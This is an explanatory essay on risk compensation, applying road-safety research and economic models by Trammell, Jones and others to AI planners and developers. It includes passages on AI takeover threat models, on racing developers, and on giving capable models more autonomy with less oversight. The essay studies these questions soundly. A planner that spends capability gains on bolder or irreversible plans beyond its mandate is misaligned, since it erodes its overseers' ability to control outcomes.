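# Risk compensation and whether more capable AI planners would fail less or attempt more

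## What is risk compensation, and why ask about it for AI planners?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take bolder actions because a safety measure or a gain in skill has made the old actions safer. A bolder action gives up more safety to gain speed, reach or reward. A driver whose car stops more quickly may follow the car in front more closely, and a climber who has learned to hold smaller grips may try a steeper wall. In a 2000 lecture surveying the subject for injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described the hypothesis as the idea that people "use up" the additional safety. Most of the research concerns road traffic, where the argument goes back at least to the 1940s.

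The same issue arises for an AI planner, a system that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner that makes fewer errors might fail less often. Or the planner or its users might respond to the improvement by attempting harder plans, until failures were about as common as before.

Writers often confuse three claims of different strength. The weakest, risk compensation, is that some people respond to some safety gains by acting more boldly. One good experiment is enough to establish it, but it leaves open how much of the gain remains. The Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, is that bolder behaviour reduces or cancels the benefit expected from a safety rule. Peltzman took the extreme position in 1975, concluding that regulation of car safety "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). The strongest claim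 is risk homeostasis. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Wilde held that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the target level of risk, the amount that people accept and return to after conditions change. On this view, every safety measure that leaves the target unchanged must eventually fail, and the effects of new dangers must also fade.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the last, as the road-safety researcher R. J. Smeed did in 1949, decades before Wilde wrote. Smeed expected motorists nearly always to offset some of the benefit of better roads, but saw no reason why they should offset exactly all of it.

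### How much of the gain is lost

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that bolder behaviour cancels. Suppose a delivery firm's vans have 100 crashes a year, and engineers calculate that new brakes would cut this to 60 if the drivers kept driving as they do now. The expected gain is 40 fewer crashes. If the vans have 70 crashes a year with the new brakes, bolder driving has cancelled 10 of the 40, a partial offset of 25%. If they have 100, the offset is full, and if they have 110, it is 125%. At 125%, the firm would have done better to keep the old brakes if it only wanted fewer crashes, though its drivers may also be delivering parcels sooner.

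Evans, in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), wrote the same relation as a formula:

actual safety change = (1 + *f*) × expected safety change

The variable *f* stands for the response of road users. It is −0.25, −1 and −1.25 in the three van cases, and it is positive if the new brakes make drivers more careful. Evans sorted 24 comparisons from traffic research by their likely value of *f* and found possible examples, some doubtful, in every range from better than expected to perverse. That spread is a reason to distrust any single figure for the offset. Evans also disliked the term risk compensation because it names the effect after one possible explanation. Drivers with better brakes may go faster because they enjoy speed, without weighing any risk.

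One of the perverse cases comes from a five-year count of pedestrians struck at 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks. Cars hit 177 people at the painted crosswalks and 31 at the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but their casualty rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans took this as clear evidence that paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security, but the evidence is weaker than that because cities do not choose at random which crosswalks to paint.

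### Belts, brakes and skill

A protective measure, such as a seat belt or helmet, makes a failure less harmful. An error-reducing measure, such as better brakes, tyres or skill, makes a failure less likely for a given action. Road-safety bodies use much the same division. The European Commission (2018), for example, separates crash avoidance from crash protection, with further headings for slowing a car just before impact and for care afterwards.

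The division matters because people seem to respond to the two kinds of measure differently. Evans found little sign that drivers change their behaviour much in response to measures that affect only the chance of death or injury in a crash. But Evans expected improvements in braking, handling or grip to improve safety less than engineers predict. Drivers notice better brakes at every junction, while a seat belt makes a difference only in a crash, which most drivers hardly ever experience.

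An experiment that Evans and a colleague published in 1976 measured the effect. Drivers sat in a stationary car at a crossroads on private land and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers who had it accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the gain.

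A capability gain lets a planner do the same task with fewer errors, or a harder task with the same number. It makes failure on a given task less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if the planner does fail, so it is more like better brakes or driving skill than a seat belt. Measures that limit the harm, as seat belts do, include backups, undo functions and sealed test environments.

Evans knew of no case in which road users had responded measurably to a safety change they could not notice. This limits the analogy between drivers and AI planners. A driver notices good brakes, but a planner may have no way to tell that it makes fewer errors than its predecessor, and if so, it has no reason to plan differently. Its developers and users will notice, though, and they can give it harder tasks.

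Writers on AI have mostly borrowed from the road-safety research on added safety measures. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies Wilde's and Peltzman's ideas to safety measures for language models, and argues that these measures move risk to places where it is harder to see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the example of seat belts to warn that operators may respond to a safety feature by using a system in riskier ways, so a more accurate component may not make the system safer. Both papers are about adding safety measures, which is a separate question from what happens when the planner itself gets better.

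### Failures per what?

The same improvement can look like a success or a failure depending on the denominator. Evans reports that a driver in a collision between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as a driver in a collision between two large ones. Yet small-car collisions produced 30% fewer casualties per registered car, after correcting for drivers' ages, because small cars hit each other much less often. Some of that difference may be due to caution, and some to who buys small cars.

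Part of the dispute over risk homeostasis comes from the same source. Wilde uses fatal accidents per head of population in *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety*, while Evans reads the theory as a claim about risk per unit of time on the road. If people drive three times as far at a third of the risk per kilometre, deaths per head stay the same, even though nobody drives more boldly. Whether the extra travel counts as compensation is a matter of definition to settle before looking at the data.

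An invented case shows how far the measures can diverge for a planner. Steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the plan. At first the planner fails on 2% of steps, and each of its 1,000 users gives it 100 ten-step plans a year. After a capability gain, it fails on 1% of steps, and its better reputation has doubled the number of users to 2,000. Each user now gives it 40 plans a year, with 40 steps in each plan.

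| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per step | 2% | 1% | down |
| Failures per plan attempted | 18% | 33% | up |
| Failed plans per user per year | 18 | 13 | down |
| Failed plans per year in total | about 18,300 | about 26,500 | up |

Every row correctly describes the same change, so a developer could truthfully advertise the first row even though a regulator could reasonably worry about the last.

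None of these counts reflects how bad a failure is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that an AI agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does. By this measure, a system that starts failing half as often but does three times the damage each time has become riskier. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because they think averaging hides rare disasters.

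### What a bolder planner would do

The formal definition of a plan comes from classical planning, an old branch of AI. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning task as a set of possible states, a set of actions, a rule for which state each action leads to, a starting state and some goal states. A plan is valid if every action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state is a goal. So a plan can fail because one of its actions is impossible when its turn comes, or because all its actions are possible but the final state isn't a goal.

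When actions succeed only with some probability, as in most real settings, describing a planner's capability takes two numbers. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth *n*, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in order. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. A more capable agent has a smaller δ, a larger *n*, or both. Their main theorem is that either improvement requires the agent to have learned a more accurate model of its surroundings. An agent that often fails at very long goals may therefore understand its world as well as one that rarely fails at short ones, and its failure rate alone would not show this.

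Because δ compares the agent with the best possible one, even a flawless planner can fail often. More skill removes the planner's own mistakes but doesn't make the goal easier. If the best possible agent could reach a goal only half the time, an agent with δ = 0 would also fail half the time.

A planner could be bolder in several ways. It could make longer plans, which have more places to go wrong. It could leave thinner margins, with less slack in time or resources and fewer checks along the way. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measure this checking by recording how often an agent looks at the current state before it takes a step that changes it. A planner could also take steps that are harder to reverse. Deleting the old database before testing the new one does not make an error more likely, but it makes any error permanent. Finally, a planner could move into new settings, where its knowledge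 is thinnest and nobody has tested it.

A planner can take on harder goals without becoming bolder. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) counts a goal with a restriction, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, as more complex than the same goal without it. A planner could use a capability gain to keep more restrictions at once, which would make it more cautious.

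### Who becomes bolder, and how one would know

The clearest statements of the analogy use mountaineering. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used it in April 2026 to explain why Claude Mythos Preview was both the best-aligned model it had released and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A seasoned guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. Anthropic wrote that the wider scope "can more than cancel out an increase in caution". Much of the added risk in this example comes from the clients' choices. Anthropic adds that people have a natural incentive to give a more capable model more autonomy and to watch it less closely. That could offset gains in safety even if the model's own choices never changed.

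Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but she would then fall from higher up, so a kind onlooker should refuse to give it to her. They argue that AI safety work may resemble the chalk if it postpones the first serious failure until the system is more powerful. They also discuss the reply that the climber could have a net, which is a protective measure rather than an error-reducing one like chalk. The argument assumes that she will fall, and the equivalent assumption is disputed for a planner that keeps improving.

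People who doubt that superior intelligence would bring decisive power argue that a smarter planner would keep taking on harder plans until it failed often again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives them some support by distinguishing the ability to solve technical problems from the ability to act where other agents respond. People and institutions can oppose or interrupt a plan, and they have more reason to do so when it is ambitious. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), on the other hand, points out that more intelligent models could avoid failures more easily and that a better model of the world makes unintended side effects less likely, though it judges the overall effect of intelligence on safety to be mixed.

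The most common measurements of AI progress can't show which of these views is right. An ordinary benchmark fixes the tasks and records how often the system fails. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, instead fixes the success rate at 50% or 80% and reports how long a task the system can complete at that rate, measured in hours of a human expert's work. Each method fixes either task difficulty or the failure rate, but the argument is about how both change when planners, or the people using them, are free to choose how much to attempt. Testing it requires evidence from that setting. If the difficulty of what they attempt rises with capability, and failures per attempt return to their old level, that would support the doubters. Their case is weaker if failures per attempt keep falling despite that freedom, or if the planner uses its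 gains for extra checks and turns down plans that it is likely to botch.

Even if most attempts failed, the doubters' conclusion about power would not follow. A plan that works one time in ten, tried twenty times, has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the tries are independent and no failure prevents the next one. The result depends heavily on those conditions. A planner that loses little by failing and can try again can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a planner whose opponents move against it after its first failure.

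## When does it pay to spend a safety gain on bolder action?

An agent that weighs costs and benefits correctly may offset a safety gain partly, fully or more than fully. The outcome depends mainly on how much the agent still stands to gain by being bolder. The example of a hypothetical driver shows why, and its calculation has the same structure as models economists use to study safety rules.

### A driver who chooses how boldly to drive

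Suppose a driver chooses a level of boldness *b*, such as a speed. More boldness always brings some benefit, but each further increase brings less. At level *b*, a small increase is worth b^(−g) per unit, where *g* sets how fast this value shrinks. Doubling boldness cuts the value to an eighth if *g* is 3, but only to 71% if *g* is 0.5. The chance of a crash is *s* times *b* squared, so doubling boldness quadruples it, and a crash causes the driver a loss of *L*. Better brakes lower *s*, and a seat belt lowers *L*.

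The driver's expected loss is the chance of a crash times its cost, or sLb². A small increase in boldness adds 2sLb per unit to that loss. A sensible driver gets bolder until the added loss equals the added benefit:

b^(−g) = 2sLb

Solving for *b* gives b = (2sL)^(−1/(g+1)). Putting this back into sLb² shows how the expected loss depends on the safety of the car:

expected loss is proportional to (sL)^((g−1)/(g+1))

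If *g* is above 1, the exponent is positive, and a safer car lowers the expected loss, though by less than if the driver changed nothing. If *g* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero, and making the car safer doesn't change the expected loss. If *g* is below 1, the exponent is negative, and a safer car raises the expected loss. The table shows the effect of an improvement that halves sL.

| *g* | Change in boldness | Change in expected loss | Offset |
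|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +19% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +41% | none | 100% |
| 0.5 | +59% | +26% | 152% |

The dividing line at 1 separates cases where the total benefit the driver could get from more boldness has a ceiling (*g* above 1) from cases where it has none (*g* of 1 or less). If crashes rose with some other power of boldness, the size of the offset would change but the dividing line would not. The figures are only an illustration, since a real driver's benefits need not follow any such formula.

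The driver is better off in every row, even the last, because they could have kept driving the old way but preferred to go faster. Whether other road users are better off depends on which part of the car improved. With *g* = 3 again, a belt that halves *L* leads to 41% more crashes, although the driver's expected loss falls by 29% because each crash does them half as much harm. Brakes that halve *s* cut both crashes and expected loss by 29%. The belt therefore makes pedestrians worse off, while the brakes make them safer. Traynor (2003), in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, concluded more generally that product safety rules increase harm to others when they reduce the loss per accident and decrease it when they reduce the number of accidents. In the driver model this holds only when *g* is above 1. Below that, better brakes cause more crashes too.

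This driver's choice of boldness depends only on the product sL, so the driver responds to a belt exactly as much as to better brakes. The real drivers Evans described respond differently to the two.

Economists usually describe the same choice as one about how much care to take. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, measured the offset with a single coefficient of diminishing returns and worked out exactly when the offset exceeds 100%. Hause also found that stronger aversion to risk makes the offset larger relative to the expected gain. A very cautious person was probably giving up more for safety in the first place, and so has more to take back.

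*Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies* (Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues, 2007) applies Hause's model to food poisoning. People spend money or effort on care, which lowers their chance of falling ill, and a safety rule lowers the loss if they fall ill. In this model the rule always makes people less careful, so illness becomes more likely. The expected loss stays the same (a full offset) if every extra dollar of care removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. It falls (a partial offset) if each further dollar removes a smaller percentage, and rises (a more than full offset) if each removes a larger one.

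### When a disaster takes the gains as well

A crash does the hypothetical driver the same harm however much the driver has gained from speed, but some disasters would also destroy the gains. The economist Philip Trammell analysed that case in 2024, using the example of an AI developer. Trammell noted that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, which may make some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would.

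In Trammell's model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its system is or how widely it deploys it. The chance that no catastrophe follows, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.72. More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work raises it. If the world survives, the developer's payoff is C + k. If it does not, the payoff is zero. The developer therefore wants to make this as large as possible:

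expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The constant *k* is the value of not acting, relative to disaster. A developer that chooses *C* = 0 is certain to survive and receives *k*. Most people would make *k* positive because they think life without advanced AI is better than a catastrophe.

A small increase in *C* raises the payoff after survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer does best by raising *C* until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If *S* is less than *k*, it should not act at all. If *S* is greater than *k*, the chance of survival at the best choice is e^(−1+k/S).

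If *k* is zero, the chance of survival is always 37%, and the developer uses the whole benefit of any safety work to increase capability. If *k* is 1, survival is certain at *S* = 1 because the developer chooses *C* = 0. The chance of survival falls to 61% at *S* = 2 and 47% at *S* = 4. If the developer had kept *C* at 1 as *S* rose from 2 to 4, the chance would have risen to 78%. It chooses *C* = 3 instead, so the offset is about 178%.

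Safety work raises survival only if *k* is negative, meaning the developer thinks doing nothing is worse than disaster. Such a developer takes large risks from the start. With *k* = −1, survival is 0.14 at *S* = 1 and 0.22 at *S* = 2. A developer with more to lose is cautious while the technology is dangerous, so it has much more caution to give up when the technology becomes safer.

One reader doubted the shape of the survival curve, since some useful AI systems pose no threat of catastrophe. Trammell replied with a curve that is almost flat at first, 1 − C²/S. With this curve and *k* = 0, survival stays at two thirds however much safety work people do. Trammell also said the curve S/(C + S) gives the same results, but its result is more extreme. If *S* is above *k*, the developer does better with every increase in *C*, so without an upper limit on *C* it keeps raising *C* indefinitely.

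### Carrots and potatoes

Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes on a fixed budget. If carrots become cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more carrots, but could buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. A shopper who finds the two vegetables interchangeable switches to carrots and buys fewer potatoes. One who wants a certain ratio of the two in a stew uses part of the saving to buy more potatoes. One who always spends half the budget on each buys more carrots and the same number of potatoes.

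The developer is like a shopper choosing between carrots (capability) and potatoes (a chance of survival). Safety work that doubles *S* lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, just as halving the price of carrots lets the shopper buy twice as many carrots and the same number of potatoes. A developer with *k* = 0 does exactly this, like a shopper who always spends half the budget on each. If *k* is positive, survival is worth something even without any capability. This makes the two closer substitutes, so the developer responds to a higher *S* by accepting a lower chance of survival in exchange for even more capability.

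Some safety work instead discourages bolder action. Suppose a technique makes a modest system much safer but does little for a far more powerful one. The developer would lose most of the benefit by moving to the powerful system, so it has less reason to move. Trammell therefore recommends, other things being equal, improving the safety of systems that developers were going to deploy anyway, but notes separate reasons to work on the most powerful systems, including that fewer people may be doing so. The same distinction applies to capability gains. If a planner becomes more reliable on ten-step plans but no better at hundred-step plans, the improvement gives it little reason to attempt the longer ones.

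### When there is little left to gain

So far the developer could always get more by raising *C*. Now suppose *C* cannot exceed 3, perhaps because raising it further would cost more than it earned. The table gives the results for *k* = 1.

| Safety work *S* | Best *C* without a limit | Survival | Best *C* with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
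| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, survival follows a U-shape as safety work increases. At first the developer stays out because the technology is too dangerous. More safety work leads it to enter, and survival then falls until *S* reaches 4. Beyond that, the developer has all the capability it can use, so further safety work only raises survival. But starting from *S* = 2, safety work would have to triple before survival returned to 0.61.

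Trammell illustrates the U-shape with aviation. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so hardly anyone would crash. After flying became safe enough for mass travel, further work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because reckless flying would save passengers little more than a few minutes. The example switches from the total number of crashes to crashes per flight, so it supports the idea of a U-shape but doesn't show one in a single measure. In motor racing, slightly more speed can win the race, so Trammell expects more of a safety gain to go into driving faster.

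In practice the limit is rarely so abrupt. The last improvements in capability usually add little value and may still add risk, so a careful developer stops slightly short of the maximum. A safety gain then moves the developer a little closer to it, and the added risk offsets a small part of the gain.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might cause human extinction. The answer depends heavily on whether wellbeing has an upper limit. In one version, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it grows slowly but without limit. The problem then has exactly Trammell's form, with *k* = 6 and *S* equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a risk of 2% a year, *S* is 5, and the society should not use the AI at all. Halving the yearly risk to 1% raises *S* to 10. The society should then use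 the AI for 40 years, which would multiply consumption by 55 but raise the total risk of extinction from zero to 33%.

Jones made up both yearly risks to show how the trade-off works. If wellbeing has an upper limit and levels off fairly quickly, the same halving of the danger raises the chosen risk of extinction from zero to only 4%. Extending Jones's equation to smaller dangers gives a chosen risk of about 5% when the yearly danger is 0.5% and under 3% when it is 0.1%, which is the turn that Trammell describes. Without the upper limit, the chosen risk at a yearly danger of 0.1% would be 61%.

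Whether there is a limit depends on what the agent wants. Jones found that people who would risk little for more consumption might risk a great deal for longer lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. In a second model with a one-off risk of extinction, the highest acceptable risk rose from 4.9% to 29% if the AI would also halve the ordinary death rate.

An AI planner's goal matters in the same way. A planner that only has to book a flight gains little from taking more risk once it can do so reliably. But a planner told to earn as much money as possible may always find a riskier plan that pays more, although its choice also depends on how it weighs losses and whether it is allowed to decline a plan.

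### Misjudging one's own safety

The calculations above assume that the developer knows the true value of *S*. If it instead always thinks *S* is twice as high as it is, then with *k* = 1 it chooses *C* = 3 when *S* is really 2, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. When *S* is really 4, it chooses *C* = 7, and survival is 0.17. Overconfidence makes survival much lower in both cases, but extra safety work lowers survival with or without overconfidence.

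A developer's error about the size of a safety improvement can change whether the improvement raises or lowers survival. Suppose a developer correctly judges that *S* is 2, and *S* then rises to 4. If the developer doesn't notice, it leaves *C* at 1 and survival rises to 0.78. If it notices correctly, survival falls to 0.47. If it believes that *S* has reached 8, survival falls to 0.17. In this model, the best safety measure is one that works better than the developer believes. Trammell points out that this is hard to arrange, because a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it. Correcting an inflated belief is easier, and Trammell suggests doing so by evaluating a model's dangers. Such tests can make a developer more cautious without making capability easier to increase.

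Nganje and colleagues tested whether reassurance makes people less careful by asking 2,552 burger eaters how they like their burgers cooked, on a scale from 1 (well done) to 3 (rare). They asked three times, two weeks apart. The average was 1.96 at first, 1.38 after a warning about dangerous bacteria, and 1.96 after a text praising new safety rules in meat plants. The researchers interpreted the return to pinker burgers as an offset that might cancel the rules' whole benefit, but the figures don't show that much. The average only returned to its level before the warning, so the praise may only have undone the warning's effect, which might have faded anyway. The study also recorded stated preferences and didn't measure what people ate. It does illustrate misplaced confidence, though, because meat that leaves a plant clean can still pick up bacteria in a shop or kitchen.

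### Are AI developers holding back?

A safety gain can lead a developer to pursue more capability only if concern about safety was holding it back before. One reader of Trammell's analysis objected that AI developers were showing no such restraint and might never do so. If they were already going as fast as they could, safety research could not speed them up, so its benefit would not be offset.

Trammell largely agreed about the present, and had never claimed to know whether the effect would be large for AI. But Trammell thought there was a good chance that developers would hold back in future. If they could build systems that promised enormous benefits but also posed large risks, fear of disaster might lead them to do much less than they could. There would then be much more caution for safety research to reduce.

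By late 2026 Anthropic had shown some restraint. In September its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. In November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said the training delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026).

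A delay with that condition creates the link the reader thought was missing, since faster safety work would bring the next round of training sooner. But it does not show that the offset is large. A developer that holds back for only six weeks has little caution to give up. This is also only one company, and a safety technique may have no effect on the speed of others that adopt it.

Safeguards can have a similar effect on releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers assess new models before deployment to decide which ones need extra safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. This was risk compensation if the safeguards allowed a riskier release that Anthropic would otherwise have held back, but not if they only reduced the risk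 of a release it would have made anyway.

According to Ortutay, Amodei has also proposed that governments block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would formalize the exchange of safety gains for capability, because companies could build more capable systems only if they also made them safer. Total risk could still fall if the law required enough extra safety at each threshold, but if it required only enough to keep risk constant, the added capability would offset the entire safety gain.

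The same reader also argued that safety research can help even if developers do compensate. The greatest danger may come from whichever developer is least worried, because it will press ahead when the others stop. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell welcomed this point and replied that concern about risk compensation was a reason to make sure safety research kept having this effect.

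### What a rival changes

Competition adds a reason to be bold, since a developer that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) let users explore this in an interactive model, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with them, introduces it with an example that imagines researchers finding a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and telling every company, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, each company chooses between safety and performance. The discovery lets it have more of both, but competition pushes companies to take the benefit as performance, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

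The model also has an upper limit, which its developers call the performance boundary. At that point, better performance is too expensive to pursue, so safety improvements reduce risk as intended. The developers conclude that such improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat about safety still have room to become bolder, so only a very large improvement is certain to help.

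Trammell and Modeling Cooperation, which made the app, disagree about how likely an offset above 100% is. Trammell thinks it should be typical when not acting is better than disaster and developers are far below their upper limit. In practice, Trammell expects most offsets to be partial, partly because developers take time to respond. Modeling Cooperation calls an offset above 100% "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because in their model it requires a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's model has no race, but it does assume that safety work helps at every level of capability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether research that makes today's systems safer would also protect much more powerful ones.

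A rival also lowers the value of not acting. If a developer stops, its competitor may take both the profits and the risks, so the developer's *k* is smaller than it would be without a rival. In Trammell's formula, cutting *k* from 1 to 0 reduces survival at *S* = 2 from 0.61 to 0.37. Further safety work then leaves survival at 0.37 instead of lowering it. In this way, competition makes the world more dangerous to begin with, but safety work then reduces caution by less because developers are already less cautious.

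How far rivals push a risky technology also depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop, while each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. A firm keeps going while its profits grow by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds, the same comparison Trammell's developer makes. Under their assumptions, two rivals take the technology at least as far as a single firm would. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, and a lower risk of disaster moves that point further out. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race forever, which would make disaster certain.

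A little experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices in a short game depended on what their opponents did and on who was ahead. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses they had not registered in advance, so the result needs repeating.

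Faster safety research can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster only when their technology gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily over time. The faster the threshold rises, the easier it is for both firms to wait for it, presumably because they lose less by waiting. A lower risk of disaster, however, favours racing. A one-off discovery that makes powerful systems less dangerous could therefore speed up a race, while steady safety progress could lead the same firms to slow down.

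## Did seat belts make drivers take more risks?

In theory an offset can be any size, so it has to be measured in each case. Few safety measures have caused a longer argument about the size of the offset than the seat belt. Between 1975 and 1993, economists working mostly from aggregate accident statistics reached answers ranging from a full offset to almost none. Later studies compared US states before and after they required people to wear belts. They found fewer deaths inside cars and, in most analyses, no clear rise in deaths outside them.

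### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. All of these except the brakes are meant to protect people in a crash. According to the Cato Institute, supporters of the belt standard predicted that the death rate among car occupants would fall by 10 to 25% by 1972. Peltzman wrote in the paper's abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, that engineering studies implied total road deaths would be 20% higher without the devices. On that estimate, the devices should have prevented 20 of every 120 deaths, or one in six.

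To check this, Peltzman fitted an equation relating past death rates to economic and other variables, used it to predict the death rate without regulation, and compared the prediction with the actual rate. In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that the research assistant who made the estimate "couldn't find any benefit". In the 1975 abstract, Peltzman called the offsets "virtually complete".

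Peltzman's offsets included both riskier driving and the safety that people would have bought without any law. If half of all buyers would have chosen belts anyway, the law is responsible only for the other half's belts, even if nobody drives differently. So a finding that regulation saved no lives does not by itself show that drivers took more risks.

National trends suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Deaths among motorcyclists also rose. Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars with more "driving intensity", his term for boldness. But the pattern appeared only in the figures over time, not when he compared different places. A summary of the book version, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more tentative than the paper, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase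 in driver risk-taking".

The study also could not isolate the effect of wearing a belt, because the federal rules required belts in cars but did not require people to wear them. New York became the first US state to require belt use in December 1984, according to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Even in the 1980s and 1990s, belt use averaged only 30% in states without such a law.

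### Re-estimating the offset

Forty professors of law and economics discussed Peltzman's study at a 1975 conference. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile of Peltzman, they criticised only the general limits of this kind of statistical analysis.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains a much harsher assessment by H. C. Joksch, along with Peltzman's reply. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Joksch rebuilt the equations for the national trends and found them too unstable to use for prediction. They also gave different effects for important factors than Peltzman's comparison of different places did.

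The instability matters because the expected benefit was small compared with how far off such an equation's predictions can be. Suppose 120 people would have died without the devices and 100 died with them. An equation that predicts 100 deaths without the devices would show no benefit, and one that predicts 140 would show twice the true benefit.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, kept Peltzman's basic model but accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved and removed proxy measures that distorted the results. Motorcyclist deaths can rise just because more people ride, even if people drive cars no differently. With these changes, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths among car occupants and had not affected pedestrian deaths, and found no evidence of riskier driving.

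Later researchers mostly found a partial offset or none. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered his result that the safety standards had saved no lives. Their own analysis of death rates suggested the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset in national trends, but the direct benefit of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

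*Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) used a model that drew on both economics and psychology. It found an offset large enough to matter, but the estimate was imprecise and depended heavily on the mathematical form of the equation. Chirinko and Harper expected that requiring restraints while relaxing speed limits would have only a modest net effect on total deaths.

None of these re-estimates supports Peltzman's full offset, but they don't establish a smaller figure either. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests up to 2006 found some offset but relied on aggregate data. Such data cannot show whether the drivers who took more risks were the ones with safer cars.

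In a 2004 chapter on the Science Serving Society website, Evans observed that US deaths per registered vehicle show no drop in response to the 1966 safety law. This doesn't settle whether Peltzman was right, because the rules applied to new cars, and old ones stay on the road for years. If replacing them took a decade, a reduction of one sixth would come to less than 2% a year, which normal variation could easily hide.

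### Comparing states before and after belt laws

A better test became possible when states began requiring people to wear seat belts. By 1997, every state except New Hampshire had passed such a law, but in different years. Some passed primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Others passed secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

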